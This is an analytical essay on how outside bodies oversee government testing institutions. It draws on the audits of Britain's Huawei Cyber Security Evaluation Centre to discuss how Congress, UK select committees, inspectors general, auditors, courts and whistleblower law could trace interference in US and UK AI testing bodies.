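Britain used scrutiny from outside the chain of command to oversee a secretive testing body for years. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to look for weaknesses in telecoms equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese company. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but it was supposed to serve British security.

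Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), whose members can see secret information, criticised this arrangement in June 2013. It thought a company policing itself was unlikely to provide enough assurance, or to appear to, and wanted employees of the intelligence agency GCHQ to staff the centre. The ISC also found that officials had known since 2003 that the phone company BT might buy Huawei equipment, but didn't tell ministers until 2006, after BT had signed the contract.

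The prime minister's National Security Adviser then reviewed the centre. He rejected the proposal to use GCHQ staff, because the testers needed Huawei's cooperation to get its code and talk to its engineers. He instead recommended an oversight board, which began work in early 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and other members came from government and the telecoms industry. The following table, based on the HCSEC Oversight Board (2016), shows how Huawei and GCHQ divided the means of control.

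| Means of control | Huawei | GCHQ |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Drafted the director's job description and ratified the choice | Agreed the description and chaired the interview panel |
| Money | Paid for the centre; its British chief executive set the director's bonus | None |
| Choice of tasks | Could influence what the budget allowed | Approved the yearly test programme |
| Staff | Employed them | Sponsored the security clearances they needed |
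| Information | Supplied software and hardware for testing | Received the test reports |
| Publication | Deputy chair of the board, which agreed its reports unanimously | Chaired the board |

### What the auditors tested

Each year the board hired the accountants Ernst & Young to check whether the centre could work without undue influence from the rest of Huawei. The auditors, who had high-level security clearances, examined six areas: finance, personnel, purchasing, test planning, Huawei's cooperation and the reporting of results. They checked whether suitable safeguards existed and whether people followed them. To test Huawei's cooperation, for example, they sampled the centre's requests and compared the delivery dates with the agreed limits of 15 working days for software and 21 weeks for hardware.

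The audit that the board received in January 2016 found four weaknesses, all of which the auditors rated low:

- The board hadn't formally approved the test plan, so it might not have noticed if Huawei had pressed the centre to change it. GCHQ had approved the plan.
- Huawei was late with one of four software requests and one of 21 hardware requests. The board accepted that a technical fault and customs delays were responsible.
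- Huawei's British chief executive had sole discretion over the director's bonus, a significant part of the director's pay.
- An encryption key of GCHQ's had expired, so the centre couldn't send it test reports electronically from 1 July to 20 November 2015.

The board kept the bonus and accepted the risk it posed. That was lenient, since a director who expects to lose money over a critical report has a reason to soften it. GCHQ was at fault for the expired key, which left it without one of its ways of detecting interference for almost five months, although the centre still told it directly about serious problems.

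The audit for 2020 also found small faults. Huawei was late renewing the letter that gave the director authority over money, staff and purchasing, and it delivered six of nine hardware requests late. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) adds a problem that was not among the auditors' findings. A contractual matter had in practice limited which products the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ now in charge, could choose to have tested. HCSEC therefore passed its independence audit in a year when the government lost some control over which products it tested.

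The board had agreed that the auditors wouldn't judge whether Huawei should own the centre, whether the testers were competent, or who could access the building and its computers. A clean audit therefore meant that the agreed safeguards had worked, but it didn't prove that nobody had influenced the centre.

### What the board found and what followed

The board's reports on Huawei's products were much harsher than its reports on the centre's independence. In March 2019 it described "serious and systematic defects" in the company's software engineering, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), though it didn't attribute them to Chinese state interference. Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post that the board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks. That year's audit of the centre's independence had found only one minor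 problem.

Also in 2019, the centre found a flaw of "national significance", which was repaired before anyone exploited it, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*. TechRound reports that the investigators considered the flaw so severe that they did not tell Huawei about it. That decision is better evidence of whom the centre served than any of the audits, because Huawei would have wanted to know.

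Publishing the defects did not get Huawei to correct its engineering. The company repaired individual faults, but the board saw no overall improvement during 2020. The government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after that year and ordered companies to remove the rest from 5G networks by the end of 2027. According to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, these measures followed a technical review of American sanctions. The sanctions had made some Huawei products harder to check, and they apparently forced the decision, although the board had also given ministers good reasons to worry.

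The board no longer exists. DSIT said the board's work had ended and that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. It is unclear whether the centre still tests equipment, or who took over those arrangements when DSIT ceased to exist. No statute required the board's yearly reports, so a department could end them without asking Parliament.

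### Applying the audit to a government body

A government could audit an AI testing institute in much the same way. Auditors could select ten tests and find out who requested each one, who changed the plan, when each office received the results, and who asked for changes to the report. The Huawei audits also show that private auditors can examine highly sensitive work and still publish useful findings. The board published its full analysis in 2016 and 2021, without a confidential annex.

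The auditors would need a written arrangement to check against. Ernst & Young had one in Huawei's letter of authority, so it could tell that the letter had lapsed. No known document states whether the White House may see the American testing centre's drafts or block its reports, so an auditor could describe what happened but couldn't say whether anyone had exceeded their authority.

The British government also had more power over Huawei than any auditor would have over a head of government. Huawei wanted to sell equipment in Britain, so it had to tolerate a board that criticised it every year. A president or prime minister who disliked an audit could refuse to renew it, unless the legislature had required it by law.

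The Huawei audits also looked only for interference by Huawei, and the auditors wouldn't necessarily have treated an instruction from GCHQ as a problem. GCHQ breaks into foreign networks as well as defending British ones, so it could have wanted the centre to keep a flaw secret for its own use. An audit of the American centre would have to cover the Commerce Department, the White House and the NSA, or it could clear the centre while missing interference by one of them.

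### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress have mostly responded to journalists' reports from June 2026. The Wall Street Journal's article on the halt in publication, carried by Hindustan Times, also reported that White House officials had told the American centre to remove its May announcement about testing agreements. If the Journal's unnamed sources were right, that instruction is much stronger evidence of White House control than the missing page alone.

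Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios on 26 June, asking them to allow publication "to the extent possible". He set no deadline and asked no questions. Writing to them was sensible if he wanted the reports back, because they could probably reverse the order, but it wasn't a way to find out who had stopped the reports.

On 3 August five Democratic senators sent a more searching letter to Cairncross, Kratsios, three cabinet secretaries (including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick) and the White House chief of staff (U.S. Senate, 2026). In the third of nine questions, they asked which agencies and officials evaluated the risks of AI models and decided whether to restrict them. They also asked how the administration recorded the changes it demanded from developers, formally or informally. They wanted a public answer within 30 days, with a classified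 annex if necessary.

Ten days later Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote only to Lutnick. He asked for the "specific justifications" for the departures of two directors, the deleted web text and the block on publication, and set a deadline of 1 September. His request would have been more useful if he had also asked who gave each order and whether Lutnick agreed with it. Lutnick could have answered the request as worded by defending every decision without revealing who had made it.

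Khanna's letter also cites a joint assessment, published in July, in which the American centre and Britain's AI Security Institute found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, didn't prevent it from attempting cyberattacks. So the reported halt in June didn't stop all public findings about named models. Khanna's complaint about Chinese models was narrower. He objected that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship. Under the administration's own AI plan, the centre was supposed to study those subjects and publish "as appropriate". Publishing on a Chinese model while withholding assessments of American ones would be consistent with a wish to protect American companies, but one joint report is weak evidence of that.

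No reply to any of these letters is publicly known. Officials may have answered privately, but Commerce's record gives little reason to expect it. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, which oversees NIST, told Lutnick that his department hadn't formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) adds that she set a new deadline of 6 November. Her complaint wasn't specifically about the testing centre, but if Commerce can ignore the committee's senior Democrat, it can ignore almost any other member of the minority.

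### When Congress changes hands

Democrats won both houses in the November elections, taking at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From 3 January 2027, their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. A subpoena for the centre's emails from the first two weeks of June could probably establish who ordered the halt, though the emails might not show this if the order was given by telephone.

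Cairncross and Kratsios would be useful witnesses. Both led offices that Congress had created, and the Senate confirmed them both, so it is harder for them to avoid testifying than for a personal adviser to the president. They could still testify without answering every question, however. *Lofgren, Whitesides Demand Transparency on OSTP Initiative Funded with NSF Money* (Office of Representative Zoe Lofgren, 2026) accuses Kratsios of deliberately avoiding questions at a July hearing about whether his office had diverted another agency's resources to its own projects. Cairncross has left the government and no longer has a job to lose, but the president could still claim that their conversations were confidential.

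Enforcing a subpoena is slow. A committee can ask the Justice Department to prosecute someone who defies it, but that department answers to the president. The committee can also sue. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021 after a settlement, which was longer than a House's two-year term. Congress can apply pressure sooner by refusing to fund an office until it answers, though the president can veto a spending bill.

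The new committees will also have many other things to investigate. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists promised inquiries on technology, many of the latest of which concern Nvidia. Lau and colleagues summarize the promised subjects without singling out government testing of AI. They also relay a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

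A special panel could be valuable because oversight is split between committees. The science committees oversee NIST and its testing centre, while the intelligence committees oversee the NSA. If the NSA told the centre to withhold a result, the science committees might notice the missing report but not learn the secret reason for it. The intelligence committees might know the reason but be unaware that the centre had objected.

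### Britain's select committees

In the House of Commons, most select committees shadow a particular department. While DSIT supervised the AI Security Institute, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee scrutinised both. This scrutiny was limited. Kyle announced the institute's change of name and purpose at a conference in Munich and wrote to the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, about it ten days later. But the committee at least had a minister's promise to keep Parliament informed.

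The prime minister's reorganisation in July 2026 removed both that minister's post and the department. The Business and Trade Committee's *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to recent changes* (2026) is dated the day after the reorganisation, which suggests that other committees were quick to take an interest. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee normally covers the Cabinet Office, where the institute now sits. It knows a great deal about the civil service, but AI testing would be a new subject for it. It isn't clear which committee now has the lead.

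MPs can change a committee's remit to match a new department, but this takes time and may break up a group of members who know the subject. When Theresa May abolished the energy department in July 2016, its committee lasted until October. If the same happened here, the committee that had followed the institute since its creation would stop scrutinising it just as the prime minister gained control. The Commons could avoid this by assigning the institute to a named committee wherever ministers put it.

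The Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other committees, questions the prime minister in public about three times a year. It could ask him whether he or his staff had delayed a report. But it has only a few hours to cover every subject in government, so it would probably need a tip that something was wrong before it raised the matter.

### Auditors, inspectors, intelligence committees and courts

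The table compares the main outside checks.

| Check | What it may see | Can it find out who gave an order? | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority on a congressional committee | Documents and witnesses it subpoenas | Yes, if officials comply | Hearings, budget limits, new laws |
| Minority members of Congress | What officials volunteer or staff leak | Rarely | Publicity |
| British select committee | Evidence from ministers and officials | Sometimes | A report, which the government normally answers within two months |
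| Intelligence committee | Secret work of the agencies it covers | Probably, inside those agencies | Mostly private pressure |
| Government auditor | Departmental records | Often in a department, seldom in a leader's office | Public recommendations |
| Inspector general | Records and staff of one department | Usually who received it, not always who sent it | Reports to the department and Congress; referral to prosecutors |
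| Court | Evidence relevant to a case, including secrets in private | Yes, if someone has the right to sue | A binding order |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Members in the minority can ask it for a review, as several House Democrats did in August over staff cuts at CISA, one of the agencies responsible for the classified AI benchmark. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*, CISA's workforce fell from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 that December. Members could similarly ask the GAO to trace every assessment the testing centre finished after May 2026 and find out where each one stopped.

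The GAO could probably scrutinize Commerce effectively but would struggle to scrutinize the White House. In 2002 it sued Vice President Dick Cheney to find out whom his energy task force had met, and a judge dismissed the case because the GAO's head had no standing to bring it. Its staff can hold security clearances, but intelligence agencies have long resisted its audits. Britain's National Audit Office has strong rights to see departmental papers, but it examines how well the government spends money, not whether its policies are wise. It could compare the tests the institute planned with those the institute completed, but it might miss an instruction that involved no spending.

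The Commerce Department's inspector general has the right to see the department's records, including those of the testing centre, and could compare drafts with published reports. This is probably the closest existing equivalent to police-patrol oversight. But the inspector general has no authority over the White House, and so could establish that a message came from there but could not make the sender explain it. The NSA has its own inspector general, so an inquiry into a dispute between the two agencies would need both inspectors to cooperate. The defence secretary can halt some investigations by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, but must tell Congress.

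Intelligence committees can see much more but can disclose little of it. American law requires the president to keep them informed of intelligence activities, and they can ask the NSA for benchmark results. An administration might argue that testing a company's model isn't an intelligence activity, but the committees also have leverage because they help set the NSA's budget. Their power depends heavily on their chairs. Hendrix and Jackson quote Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complaining that the chairman had left the committee out of interviews with Nvidia's chief executive and general counsel.

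Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) can't give orders, but its criticism of the Huawei centre led to changes there within a year. Its remit covers the intelligence agencies and listed parts of other departments, and it's doubtful whether the AI Security Institute is on the list. The ISC must send its reports to the prime minister before publication, and he can insist on removing material that would harm the agencies' work. It sent a report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019, and the public didn't see it until July 2020. If the ISC reported on the institute, the prime minister would be clearing a report on a body he now supervises through his own department.

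Courts have the strongest powers but hear cases only from people with a legal right to sue. A dismissed tester might have that right. A member of the public who wants to read an unpublished assessment can request it under the Freedom of Information Act and then sue for it, but the government can withhold classified information and many internal drafts. A developer that objects to export controls on its model has fewer options, because the export control statute excludes most ordinary court review. The five senators asked the administration what appeal it offered such companies.

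A statutory duty to publish makes a breach easier to see but doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct it. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office is legally required to post its annual reports online. It removed all of them from public view in 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said foreign adversaries might use AI to find American weaknesses in the reports. The defence secretary had earlier ordered cuts of about 74% to the office's staff and nearly 80% to its budget. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross could point to the missing reports and demand an explanation by letter, but a letter can't force the Pentagon to restore them.

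### Protection for staff who report interference

Most of these investigators need someone inside to tell them where to look. American law protects most civil servants from punishment for disclosing what they reasonably believe is lawbreaking, serious mismanagement, an abuse of authority or a specific danger to public safety. Since 2012 it has also protected disclosures about the suppression or distortion of research, if the employee reasonably believes that it causes one of those harms. A tester might be protected for disclosing that an official deleted a warning about a dangerous model, but probably not for disclosing that an official delayed a routine report for a month.

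Whom a tester can tell about results depends on whether the results are classified. US law doesn't protect someone who gives classified results to a newspaper, but the tester can take them to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals. NSA employees have a separate and generally weaker system, in which complaints go through inspectors general to the intelligence committees. In Britain, civil servants can complain to the Civil Service Commission if someone asks them to breach their code of honesty and impartiality, but leaking secret information can be a crime even when the leak serves the public interest.

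In August 2026, the Commerce Department revised its scientific integrity policy and dropped commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data, along with a provision for independent review, according to a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Critics were mainly concerned about the census and economic statistics, but Wyden (2026) named NIST among the scientific bodies at risk. There is no evidence that the department made the change because of the testing centre. Even so, a tester who objects to an altered finding can no longer cite those commitments and has to rely on more general laws and on presidential orders about scientific standards.

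Formal protection may also come too late, since an appeal against dismissal can take years. This helps explain why the two sources who spoke to the Associated Press in November, in a story carried by ABC News, had already left the government. Testers who don't want to risk dismissal by complaining can still save dated drafts and written requests for changes in the centre's official files. Federal law generally requires agencies to preserve such records, so an investigator with a subpoena could find them years later even if no one had complained.
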